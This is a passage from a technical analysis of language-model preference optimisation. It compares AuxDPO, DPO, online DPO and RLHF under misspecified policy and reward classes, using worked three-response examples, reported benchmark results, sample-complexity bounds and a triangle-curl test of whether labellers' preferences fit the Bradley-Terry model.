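All three hold at $\varphi = -0.5$ and $a - b = 1.5$, so in Gopalan and colleagues' calculation at $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO gives $\theta = -0.50$ and an expected reward of 1.20 for both the skewed and the balanced counts. They also ran two other variants of DPO on the skewed counts. IPO uses a squared loss, and DPOP adds a term that encourages a high probability for preferred responses. Both moved $\theta$ in the wrong direction, as DPO does, but only to 0.10.

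In its exact form, AuxDPO is equivalent to fitting an unrestricted reward to the comparisons and then taking the RLHF step. It restores, within one loss, the two stages that DPO had merged. Like unrestricted Bradley-Terry fitting, it also needs comparisons that link the responses to one another. If the data contained only comparisons between responses 1 and 3, DPO would settle at $\theta = 1$. AuxDPO would have the single equation $\varphi + a - b = 1$, which any $\theta$ can satisfy with a suitable offset, so the data would not determine the policy. DPO's restricted policy class is a source of error, but it also lets DPO draw conclusions about responses that nobody compared directly.

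### What happens when β is not large

The formal guarantee is that, for any chosen tolerance, AuxDPO comes within that tolerance of the RLHF solution once $\beta$ is large enough. The example is small enough to check what this leaves out. With the true reward and no approximation, the first-order condition for the RLHF optimum is

$$\theta = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[-\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\sinh\theta}{2 + \cosh\theta}\right].$$

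The term $-1/(2\beta)$ is the natural-gradient step, which AuxDPO reproduces. The other term appears because the gradients change as the policy moves, and it shrinks as $\beta$ grows and $\theta$ stays near zero. At $\beta = 10$ the exact solution is −0.053, and AuxDPO gives −0.050. At $\beta = 1$ the exact solution is about −1.0, twice AuxDPO's −0.5.

| Method at β = 1 | Counts for pairs 1-2, 2-3, 3-1 | θ | Expected reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
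|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| AuxDPO | either | −0.50 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Exact RLHF | none needed | −1.00 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

AuxDPO removes the dependence on counts, which is the more damaging error here, but obtains less than half of the available increase in reward. It achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement in the objective that RLHF maximises, which is reward minus the KL penalty. With balanced counts, it barely outperforms DPO.

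The gap between AuxDPO and the RLHF optimum widens quickly below $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the RLHF optimum is at $\theta = -3.7$, with an expected reward of 1.95, while AuxDPO stops at $-1.0$, with 1.42. Whether $\beta$ counts as large depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward moves the RLHF optimum exactly as halving $\beta$ does. In practice, $\beta$ is large enough when training barely changes the policy, but developers usually fine-tune a model to change its behaviour. In an earlier talk, Gopalan (2025) claimed only that the remedy could alleviate "some, if not all" of DPO's problems.

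### From every response to a dataset

A language model has too many possible responses for each to have an offset. Gopalan and colleagues therefore give offsets only to the responses in the training data, which makes $2n$ offsets for $n$ preference pairs. They replace the exact constraint with a penalty. Let $h_i(\theta)$ be the difference between the two implicit rewards in pair $i$, and let the superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and the other response. The loss is

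$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(h_i(\theta) + \delta_i^w - \delta_i^l\big) + \lambda\,\bigg\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\delta_i^w g_i^w + \delta_i^l g_i^l\big)\bigg\|^2.$$

The average inside the penalty estimates $A\delta$, so a large $\lambda$ pushes the offsets towards the null space of $A$. The estimate is accurate only if the responses were sampled from the reference policy, and those in a public dataset assembled from other models' output were not.

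For models with few trainable parameters, Gopalan and colleagues describe a stricter alternative. They compute a basis for the null space of the dataset's gradients in advance and let the offsets vary only along it. For large models, even storing all the gradients is impractical, so they apply the penalty to one batch $\mathcal{B}$ of pairs at a time and maximise

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} \log\sigma(m_i) - \lambda_{\text{null}}\,\big\|A_{\mathcal{B}}\,\delta_{\mathcal{B}}\big\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{amp}}\,\big\|\delta_{\mathcal{B}}\big\|^2.$$

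Here $m_i$ is the reward difference with the offsets included, and $A_{\mathcal{B}}$ holds the gradients of the batch's responses. The last term, weighted by 0.01, favours large offsets. Gopalan and colleagues include it, together with a floor or a normalisation step, to keep the offsets from shrinking to zero. A cap holds each offset below 1 in absolute value.

The offsets take up almost no memory, since 680,000 numbers fit in about 3 megabytes. The gradients need much more, because each column of $A_{\mathcal{B}}$ has as many entries as the model has trainable parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB on each of six devices, while DPO reserved about 26 GiB. The memory allocated to stored data differed little, at 17.4 and 16.3 GiB, so the extra demand seems to come from temporary computations. DPO is appealing partly because it needs relatively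 little memory and computation, and a developer with three times the memory could use other methods.

### Results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B (B stands for billion parameters) and tested them on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry, each with ten options. RewardBench v2 has about 1,870 prompts and tests whether a model can recognise the best of several responses. In the in-domain setting, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the cross-domain setting, they trained on UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset, and tested on the benchmark.

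For the 8B model they measured how often the answer that the model generated to an MMLU-Pro question was correct, in per cent:

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.37 | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 | 39.26 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.37 | 46.60 | 47.17 | 48.25 | 51.95 |

AuxDPO's lead over DPO is 12 points after cross-domain training on UltraFeedback and 5 points after in-domain training. In the cross-domain case, DPO lowered the model's accuracy in five of the ten subjects that Gopalan and colleagues list. In law, for example, accuracy fell from 27.25% to 23.61%. AuxDPO raised accuracy in all ten subjects, reaching 34.50% in law.

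The 14-point gain on exam questions is odd, because the model can hardly have learned that much chemistry or law from UltraFeedback's general preference data. Some of the gain may come from the model following the question format better and giving answers that the scoring can recognise. That would still be a useful improvement, but it would be little evidence that AuxDPO had recovered a hidden reward.

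Gopalan and colleagues also checked whether each model gave the preferred response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training setting. IPO beat AuxDPO in one combination, the 1B model on MMLU-Pro after UltraFeedback training. The widest gaps were on RewardBench v2 after UltraFeedback training, where DPO lowered Qwen's accuracy by 8.16% and AuxDPO raised it by 18.36%.

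These percentages are changes relative to the untrained model, which makes some of the differences look larger than they are. For the 8B model on MMLU-Pro, the in-domain gains are 57.14% for DPO and 63.26% for AuxDPO, and the cross-domain gains are 8.16% and 14.28%. All four are whole multiples of 1/49, which suggests that the untrained model ranked 49% of the pairs correctly. If so, DPO reached 77% accuracy in-domain and 53% cross-domain, and AuxDPO was three points higher on each, at 80% and 56%.

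Results on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons, follow the same pattern. With the 1B model, in-domain training raised accuracy by 17.92% under DPO, 23.70% under IPO and 25.01% under AuxDPO. In the cross-domain setting, DPO lowered accuracy by 1.19%, IPO and DPOP raised it by about 1% or less, and AuxDPO raised it by 13.06%.

In the capacity experiment, AuxDPO had a large advantage over DPO in the most restricted settings, where Gopalan and colleagues trained only the final block of layers or only rank-4 adapters within that block. A small policy class would explain that advantage, but it does not obviously explain why AuxDPO gained more cross-domain than in-domain across the experiment.

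None of the language-model experiments includes two-stage RLHF, which is a serious omission because AuxDPO is meant to reach the policy that RLHF would find. AuxDPO beats DPO, IPO and DPOP on held-out accuracy, which shows that it is a better way to train these models on these data. Showing that it moves towards the RLHF solution would require training a reward model, optimising the same policy class against it at the same $\beta$, and comparing the resulting policies. The slides for Gopalan and colleagues' ICLR 2026 talk also compare AuxDPO with the RLHF solution in pictures, but give numerical results only for accuracy. No independent replication appears to have been published.

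### How much freedom the null space leaves

The derivation gives every possible response an offset, so there are far more offsets than parameters and the null space is very large. The implementation has far fewer offsets than parameters. For the 8B model trained on UltraFeedback, there are about 680,000 offsets and 8 billion parameters. Gopalan and colleagues say the offsets add little to the size of the training problem because $n$ is typically much smaller than $d$.

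The same fact undermines the constraint. The offsets satisfy $A\delta = 0$ only if the responses' gradients, weighted by the offsets, sum to exactly zero. In a space of 8 billion dimensions, 680,000 gradients will generally be linearly independent, so every offset must be zero. A response that occurs twice in the data would be an exception, because its two gradients could cancel. Otherwise the null space contains only the zero vector, and AuxDPO with an exact constraint is the same as DPO.

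Working batch by batch widens the mismatch between parameters and offsets. Gopalan and colleagues used four pairs per device, which gives eight offsets. The mismatch also remains in the restricted settings, because rank-4 adapters in a single block still have tens of thousands of parameters, while 80% of RewardBench v2 supplies only a few thousand offsets.

If a dataset had many more pairs than the model had parameters, the opposite problem would arise because the offsets could fit the labels whatever $\theta$ was. Adding the same number to both offsets in a pair changes $A\delta$ but not the predicted choice, so with enough pairs, such shifts could make almost any set of offsets satisfy the constraint. The example with only responses 1 and 3 is a small case of this situation, which is normal in preference datasets because most responses are compared with just one other.

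The offsets in the experiments are nonzero because the penalty is soft and because extra terms in the code keep them from vanishing. How soft the penalty is depends heavily on the formula. Suppose every gradient had length 10, all were perpendicular to one another, and every offset equalled 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty averaged over the full dataset would be about 0.00015, which is negligible beside an initial loss of 0.69 per pair and would hardly restrict the offsets. The batch formula takes a sum instead of an average, and its penalty for four pairs would be 800, enough to suppress nearly all the offsets. Neither formula would confine the offsets to a null space of the kind in the theorem.

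### What may explain the gains

The following explanation for the accuracy gains is an inference from the formulas, and Gopalan and colleagues did not test it.

A single pair with offsets $c$ and $-c$ has a penalty of $\lambda_{\text{null}}\, c^2\, \|g^w - g^l\|^2$ in the batch formula. This penalty is small when the two responses have nearly the same gradient, which is likely when their text is nearly the same. For such a pair, large offsets add little penalty and supply much of the reward difference needed to lower the loss, so the pair has less weight in the update of $\theta$. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50, and offsets of 1 and −1 would reduce it to 0.12. AuxDPO would therefore train the policy less than DPO does on pairs with similar responses, and about as much on the rest.

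Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give independent evidence in *Unintentional Unalignment* that such pairs do harm. They studied *likelihood displacement*, in which DPO widens the gap between two responses while the probability of the preferred one falls, and traced it to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations in the model. In one experiment they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised term for the preferred response, which is how they classify DPOP. Their measure of similarity differs from the distance between gradients in the AuxDPO penalty, although the two should often agree.

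Gopalan and colleagues' test of the penalty weight fits this account reasonably well. They trained the 1B model on MMLU-Pro with four values of $\lambda$. Accuracy rose by 44.62% at $\lambda = 10$, 45.83% at 1, 42.21% at 0.1 and 39.27% at 0.01, compared with 39.58% for DPO. Under the weakest penalty, the offsets can grow for every pair and AuxDPO loses its advantage, so the offsets help only when something limits them. But raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 barely reduced the gain, although the stronger penalty should have pushed most offsets close to zero and AuxDPO close to DPO. A few pairs with nearly identical gradients would still keep their offsets at $\lambda = 10$.

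The code, as described, counts against the explanation. The offsets are inside the bracket that $\beta$ multiplies, so the cap of 1 limits their combined contribution to $2\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that would lower a pair's initial weight only from 0.50 to 0.45, which seems too little to produce a 12-point difference. In the main formula, the offsets are outside the bracket, where they could have the full effect.

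Running DPO without offsets, and with similar pairs removed or given less weight, would be an easy way to find out. If this matched AuxDPO's performance, developers could get most of the benefit without the gradient computations, and AuxDPO's gains would have little to do with misspecification. If AuxDPO still outperformed it, that would be better evidence that the null-space penalty does what the theory intends, even at sizes where the null space is empty.

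## When the reward model is limited too

In the one-parameter example, RLHF finds the best policy in the class because it uses the true rewards. But a developer has to learn those rewards from the same comparisons that DPO uses, with a reward model that is also a network of limited size.

Shi and colleagues ask which method returns the better policy when the policy, the reward model or both are misspecified. They separate two sources of difference in policy quality. The first depends only on what each model can express, so it remains even with unlimited labels and exact optimisation. The second appears when labels are scarce, because one method may need more labels than the other to learn the same preferences.

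### One limited model

Let $V(\pi)$ denote a policy's expected true reward minus its KL penalty. With unlimited labels, we can rank the two methods by $V$ in three situations, with a short argument for each.

If neither model is limited, both methods reach the optimum.

If only the policy is limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. RLHF's reward model recovers the true reward, so its second stage maximises $V$ over the policy class. DPO chooses a policy from the same class, so its policy can't have a higher $V$.

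If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model, and its policy class contains the optimal policy, so it reaches the highest possible $V$. RLHF optimises over the same policy class against a wrong reward and can at best match that value.

The example with three responses shows how large these differences can be. Suppose the restricted reward model can assign only the scores $\varphi$, $-\varphi$ and 0, which are the implicit rewards of the one-parameter policy. The table gives $V$ at $\beta = 1$ from a uniform start, for the skewed counts (5, 5 and 50) and the balanced counts (10 of each pair).

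| Restricted model | RLHF, skewed | RLHF, balanced | DPO, skewed | DPO, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Policy only | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.84 | 1.11 |
| Reward model only | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Both | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 1.11 |

When only the reward model is restricted, RLHF depends on the pair counts, as DPO does. A reward model trained on the skewed counts learns the same scores that DPO did, giving the best response the lowest score. The flexible policy follows these scores exactly and ends up worse than the starting policy, whose $V$ is 1.

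### Both models limited

In the last row the two methods agree, and Shi and colleagues prove that they always do when the two classes match. Classes match if the reward model can express the implicit reward of every policy in the class and no other rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. The first stage of RLHF and DPO then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same reward $\hat r$. The second stage of RLHF maximises expected $\hat r$ minus the KL penalty. With no limit on the policy, its solution would be $\pi_{\hat r}$, the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Because the classes match, this policy is in the class, so RLHF returns the same policy as DPO.

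This result qualifies the case for AuxDPO, which is meant to find the policy that RLHF would find with the true reward. When the reward model is limited in the same way as the policy, two-stage RLHF also fails to find that policy, and falls short by exactly as much as DPO does.

If both models are limited in different ways, either method can do better. In the three-response example, suppose the policy still has one parameter, but the reward model can only give response 2 a bonus $\psi$, with the other two responses fixed at zero. This reward model cannot express the true rewards, because responses 1 and 3 always tie. Under either set of counts it learns $\psi = 1.42$, and RLHF then moves the policy to $\theta = -0.93$, close to the optimum of −1.0. The resulting $V$ is 1.15, compared with 0.84 or 1.11 for DPO, depending on the counts.

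A reward model that can only give a bonus to response 1 has the same number of parameters but produces the opposite ranking. On the skewed counts, it learns a bonus of 0.80, and RLHF's $V$ of 0.82 is slightly below DPO's 0.84. On the balanced counts, response 1 wins half of its comparisons, so the learned bonus is zero and RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, with a $V$ of 1.00 compared with 1.11 for DPO.

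A developer therefore cannot choose between the methods by counting parameters or by measuring accuracy on the comparison data. On the skewed counts, the reward model that favours response 1 predicts the labellers' choices better than the one that favours response 2, with an average loss per comparison 0.06 above the lowest possible value, against 0.10 for the other. It fits better because 50 of the 60 comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, to which the other model assigns equal rewards. Yet RLHF produces a much worse policy with it, because a model can fit the data well by being right about frequent pairs while being wrong about the reward differences that determine which way $\theta$ should move.

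Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score. The reward model and the policy may therefore share an architecture, a size and even their initial weights, which makes it implausible that one has no limits while the other is severely restricted. But similar networks can still express different sets of rewards, because the policy's implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities over tokens, while the reward model's score is one number computed from the whole response.

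### What fresh comparisons change

Online DPO samples pairs from the current policy during training and gets new labels for them, so the pair counts no longer come from a fixed dataset. Shi and colleagues give a three-response example in which this does not remove the disadvantage DPO has when only the policy is limited.

The reason is visible in the update rules. For two responses sampled from the current policy, let $\Delta r^*$ be the difference between their true rewards, $\Delta \hat r$ the difference between their implicit rewards, and $\Delta g$ the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities. RLHF with the true reward changes the parameters in the direction

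$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta r^* - \Delta \hat r)\,\Delta g\big],$$

while online DPO changes them in the direction

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta \hat r)\big)\,\Delta g\big].$$

RLHF balances errors in reward differences, while online DPO balances errors in choice probabilities. The logistic function flattens out for large differences, so an error of 1 in the difference between two rewards that are far apart barely changes the predicted choice probability. Both expressions are zero at the same policy if the policy class can remove every error. Otherwise, the remaining errors have to cancel, and the two methods weight them differently.

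In the one-parameter example, online DPO settles at $\theta = -0.87$, where $V$ is 1.152, still slightly below the 1.154 at the RLHF optimum. Suitable pair counts can produce any $\theta$ between −2 and 1, so some fixed mixture of pairs would put DPO exactly at the optimum, but sampling from the policy does not produce that mixture.

In the same calculation, online DPO does better than RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward model is restricted in the same way as the policy. Its $V$ is still 1.152, because it never uses the reward model, while the other two both get 0.84 on the skewed counts and 1.11 on the balanced ones. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can outperform both in this situation.

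In that comparison, online DPO can ask labellers new questions, while RLHF is limited to its original dataset. A developer using RLHF could also collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and refit the reward model to them. With matching classes, the refitted reward model and the policy would settle at the same $\theta = -0.87$. The gain therefore comes from collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, and RLHF could achieve it at the same labelling cost.

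### The tests on GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues also compared the methods on text, using GPT-2 Large (a 2019 model with 774 million parameters) and three random seeds. Their data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which labellers recorded separately which of two responses was better and which was safer.

The setup differs from that of the theorems in several respects. Shi and colleagues obtained a weak reward model by training it on the safety labels, which measure something other than the preference it is meant to predict. Its errors therefore need not resemble those of a model trained on the right labels but with too little capacity. If RLHF does badly with this reward model, the wrong labels are enough to explain the result.

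Online DPO received exact preferences from an oracle, a fixed scorer that stands in for the true reward. Any lead over ordinary DPO may therefore come from cleaner labels as well as better-placed comparisons.

For the second stage of RLHF, Shi and colleagues used pairwise regression instead of PPO. This method uses a squared error to fit the difference between two responses' implicit rewards to the difference between their reward-model scores. If the pairs come from the current policy, the regression's gradient is proportional to the RLHF gradient above, so it stops at the same policies. If they come from a fixed dataset, the regression is another weighted projection, and the result for a limited policy would again depend on the pair counts.

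These runs used three seeds and one small model, so they can check that the predicted orderings are possible outside a table of three responses, but they cannot measure how often developers of current models encounter each situation.

### Bounds for a finite number of labels

The results so far assume unlimited labels. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier compared the two methods when only $n$ labelled comparisons are available. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features and that the policy's log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. They also assume that the reward features can be built from the policy features, which ensures that the policy class contains the optimal policy.

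Their measure is the shortfall in expected true reward relative to the best possible policy, with no KL penalty. Both methods share a term for the cost of staying near the reference policy. The remaining terms, leaving out constants and logarithms, are

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

With 1,000 features on each side, $\beta = 0.1$ and 10,000 comparisons, the RLHF term is 0.32 and the DPO term is 1.0. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so a bound as large as the DPO term guarantees nothing. With a million comparisons, the DPO term is the smaller one, at 0.01 compared with 0.03 for RLHF. The two terms are equal at $n = d/\beta^2$, which is 100,000 here, although the omitted constants could change that number substantially.

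Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF has the advantage when there are fewer comparisons than parameters, which they describe as the usual situation for large language models. The conclusion is weaker than the formulas suggest, because their DPO bound holds only once $n$ is large enough. They also observe that DPO's bound is worse when $\beta$ is small. Choosing $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ brings the DPO term to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the two methods' bounds then differ only in the number of dimensions. Imperfect optimisation does not change the comparison much, since the extra error shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps for both methods.

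They also consider the case where the linear reward model can match the true reward only to within $\epsilon$. RLHF then has an additional error of up to $2\epsilon$ that more data cannot reduce. DPO's additional error is at most the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a term proportional to $\beta$, and a developer can shrink that term by lowering $\beta$ as data accumulate. This agrees with the ordering that Shi and colleagues prove for a limited reward model and an adequate policy.

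Lowering $\beta$ does not fix the problem of a policy class that is too small. In the one-parameter example with skewed counts, DPO returns $\theta = 0.40/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\theta$ is 4.0 and the policy gives response 1 a probability of 98%. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the expected reward approaches 1, although the same class contains policies with an expected reward close to 2.

Shi and colleagues therefore change the earlier analysis in two ways. They allow the policy class to exclude the optimal policy, which reverses the ordering when the reward model is adequate, and they judge policies by the objective both methods are meant to maximise, including the KL penalty. They also give a reason why learning a policy might require more labels than learning a reward. In Nika and colleagues' bounds, RLHF benefits if $d_R$ is much smaller than $d_P$, but nothing in the single-step setting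 makes it smaller. Nika and colleagues expect a larger difference in sequential problems, where each action leads to a new state, and writing text one token at a time is such a problem.

### Scoring a response and choosing each token

A reward model reads a finished response and returns one score. A language model has to commit itself to each token before it knows the rest, so the optimal policy must reflect how well the response is likely to turn out from each point onwards. Shi and colleagues express this through a value $q^*$ for every partial response:

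$$q^*(x, y_{1:t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, x, y_{1:t}\big].$$

The expectation runs over the ways in which the reference policy might complete the first $t$ tokens. For a large $\beta$, $q^*$ is close to the average reward of those completions, and for a small $\beta$ it is close to the reward of the best one. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by

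$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(x, y_{1:t}) - q^*(x, y_{1:t-1})}{\beta}\right),$$

so it favours tokens that raise the value of what can follow. When the response is complete, $q^*$ equals the true reward. Adding up the logarithms of these factors over all the tokens therefore gives back the reward divided by $\beta$, minus the constant $\log Z(x)$, as in the original derivation.

An example with two-token responses shows the extra work. The first token is A or B, two second tokens are possible after each, and the reference policy chooses uniformly at each step. After A, one second token earns a reward of 2 and the other earns 0. After B, both earn 1. At $\beta = 1$, the value of A is $\log\frac{e^2+1}{2} \approx 1.43$ and the value of B is 1, so the optimal policy starts with A 61% of the time, even though the average reward is 1 after either token.

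A reward model has to learn only the rewards 2, 0 and 1, but the policy also has to learn the figure of 1.43, because its probabilities must sum to one at every position. After B, the two continuations are equally good and each keeps its probability of one half, so the second token contributes nothing to the implicit reward. The policy must therefore also get the first token's probability right to express the difference between a response that starts with B and the best response, which starts with A.

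RLHF also ends with a policy that must represent these values, so the argument does not help RLHF if the policy class is too small to do so. RLHF's advantage is that in the second stage, the policy can learn the value of A by generating many responses and having the reward model score them, which takes computation but no further labels. DPO has to infer the value of A from the labelled comparisons.

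### A two-token task with a sparse reward

Shi and colleagues prove a theorem about how this difference affects the number of labels needed. In their task, every response has two tokens and the reward is *sparse*, meaning that only $k$ of its $d$ feature weights are nonzero. The weights that DPO has to learn also include the value of the first token, and they designed the task so that adding this value destroys the sparsity.

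Sparsity helps because the learner can look for a few important features instead of estimating every weight. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, proved that the best achievable error for a preference model with $d$ weights is normally of order $d/n$, and falls to order $\frac{k}{n}\log\frac{d}{k}$ when the reward is $k$-sparse. Shi and colleagues build on these results. In their task, reward learning has error at most of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO has error at least of order $d/n$.

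With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69. Ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons as reward learning to reach the same accuracy. With 100,000 features of which 10 matter, it would need about 870 times as many.

The proof, however, covers only large datasets. The lower bound for DPO requires $n$ to be of order $d^2 \log d$, which for 1,000 features means about 7 million comparisons. The DPO error is then of order 0.00014 and the reward-learning error of order 0.00001, so the theorem establishes a large relative advantage when both errors are already very small. A dataset of 340,000 comparisons, the size of UltraFeedback, would satisfy the condition for only about 250 features. Language models have many more parameters than their developers have comparisons, and the theorem does not cover that case.

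How the reward model is trained also matters. The favourable rate holds for an $\ell_0$ estimator, which directly limits the number of nonzero weights. An exhaustive search for the best 10 features out of 1,000 would have to consider about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ combinations. The practical alternative is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss and drives many of them to zero. Yao and colleagues show that it comes near the optimal rate under mild conditions on how the features vary together. But in the range of $n$ where the lower bound for DPO applies, the bound that Shi and colleagues give for the $\ell_1$ estimator does not fall below $d/n$. Their theorem therefore shows an advantage over DPO only for a reward-learning procedure that is infeasible for large $d$, and leaves open whether the feasible one also has an advantage.

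Developers normally fit a neural reward model by ordinary maximum likelihood instead of using either estimator. This method does not favour sparse solutions, so for a linear reward the classical rate of $d/n$ applies again. For the advantage to carry over to language models, human preferences would have to depend on relatively few of the features that a pretrained network computes, and ordinary training would have to find those features without an explicit penalty. Experiments by Yao and colleagues on language-model alignment data give some evidence that preferences are sparse, since methods that exploit sparsity needed fewer comparisons and predicted preferences more accurately.

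## Preferences that no score or logistic curve describes

The comparison of RLHF and DPO has so far assumed that a true reward exists and that labellers' choices follow from it through the logistic function. If either assumption is wrong, neither method has the target set out in the derivation. Wills and colleagues isolate this failure from the effects of limited policy classes by letting the model give any response any score.

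### The triangle condition

It is easiest to see what the Bradley-Terry model requires after converting each choice probability into log-odds:

$$f(y,y') = \log \frac{p^*(y \succ y')}{1 - p^*(y \succ y')}.$$

A probability of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the difference between two rewards. Adding the differences around any three responses uses each reward once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum

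$$\operatorname{curl} f = f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1)$$

must be zero. The converse also holds. If the sum is zero for every three responses, pick any response $y_0$ and give each response $y$ the score $f(y,y_0)$. The differences between these scores then reproduce all the log-odds.

Wills and colleagues define the *triangle-curl* $\mathcal{I}$ as the average of $(\operatorname{curl} f)^2$ over three responses drawn independently from the data distribution. They prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, apart from cases of probability zero.

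### A cycle, a consistent order and a mixed pool

A cycle is the most obvious violation of the condition. Suppose labellers prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each in two thirds of comparisons. Each log-odds is $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the sum is 2.08 rather than zero. With equal pair counts, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. With 10 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 10 of 2 and 3, and only one of 3 and 1, a tabular policy with a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$ gives response 1 a probability of 51%. If responses 1 and 2 are the rarely compared pair instead, response 2 gets the highest probability. The pair counts therefore determine which response ranks first, even though the preferences are symmetric across the three responses.

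Preferences can also break the condition without a cycle. Suppose labellers prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each with log-odds of 1. The order is consistent, but under Bradley-Terry the log-odds for 1 over 3 should be the sum of the other two, which is 2. That would mean 88% of labellers prefer 1 to 3, when only 73% do. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted score differences are 0.68 between neighbouring responses and 1.37 between 1 and 3. The scores rank the responses correctly but space them wrongly, and the spacing determines how far DPO shifts the policy.

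Even when labellers' pairwise preferences form a consistent order, the fitted scores may not preserve it. Suppose labellers prefer response 1 to response 2 in 52% of comparisons, 1 to 3 in 55%, and 2 to 3 in 88%. Response 1 beats both of the others, but if each pair is compared equally often, response 2 gets the highest score because it wins 68% of its comparisons overall, while response 1 wins 54%.

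In the third example, half of the labellers score responses 1, 2 and 3 as 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent and score all three 0. Each group follows Bradley-Terry exactly, but the pool does not. In the pool, 69.0% prefer 1 to 2, 69.0% prefer 2 to 3 and 74.1% prefer 1 to 3, which gives log-odds of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. Under Bradley-Terry, the last figure would be the sum of the first two, 1.60, or 83.3% of choices. No win rate in the pool can exceed 75%, because the indifferent half splits evenly.

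The table assumes that all responses are drawn uniformly and independently. Three draws give three different responses only 2/9 of the time, and the curl is zero when any response repeats. The *excess loss* is the average loss of the best scores minus the average loss of a predictor that knows every choice probability.

| Example | Log-odds for 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 1 over 3 | Curl | Triangle-curl | Bound on excess loss | Actual excess loss |
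|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.69, 0.69, −0.69 | 2.08 | 0.961 | 0.0400 | 0.0378 |
| Consistent order | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.222 | 0.0093 | 0.0074 |
| Two groups | 0.80, 0.80, 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.068 | 0.0028 | 0.0023 |

### The error that a larger model cannot remove

The bound in the table comes from a theorem by Wills and colleagues. For a class $\mathcal{S}$ of scores,

$$\text{smallest excess loss in } \mathcal{S} \;\le\; \frac{1}{8}\,\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta s - \Delta s^*)^2\big] + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

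Here $s^*(y)$ is the average log-odds of $y$ against a randomly drawn response, and $\Delta$ is the difference between two responses' scores. The proof starts from the fact that the curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/4, so the excess loss is at most one eighth of the squared error in the log-odds. No score's differences are closer to the true log-odds in squared error than $\Delta s^*$, so this error splits into the distance from the class to $s^*$ and a remainder. The remainder equals $\mathcal{I}/3$, and one eighth of it is $\mathcal{I}/24$.

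A larger network shrinks the first term towards zero, at the rate given earlier for smooth targets. It does not change the second term, because triangle-curl is a property of the labellers. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound of $\delta^2 \mathcal{I}/6$, which holds when the true and predicted probabilities all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Under that condition, a nonzero curl guarantees some loss at every network size, though the guaranteed loss may be small. At $\delta = 0.05$, the lower bound is a hundredth of the curl term in the upper bound. The theory also excludes pairs on which labellers are unanimous, because the log-odds for those pairs are infinite.

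It is not yet known how large the problem is in practice. Wills and colleagues leave building an estimator for triangle-curl to future work. Many preference datasets would not support one directly, because they have only two responses per prompt and a triangle needs three. With such data, inconsistent preferences affect a large model only through what it carries over from one prompt to another.

### Accuracy on pairs and the quality of responses

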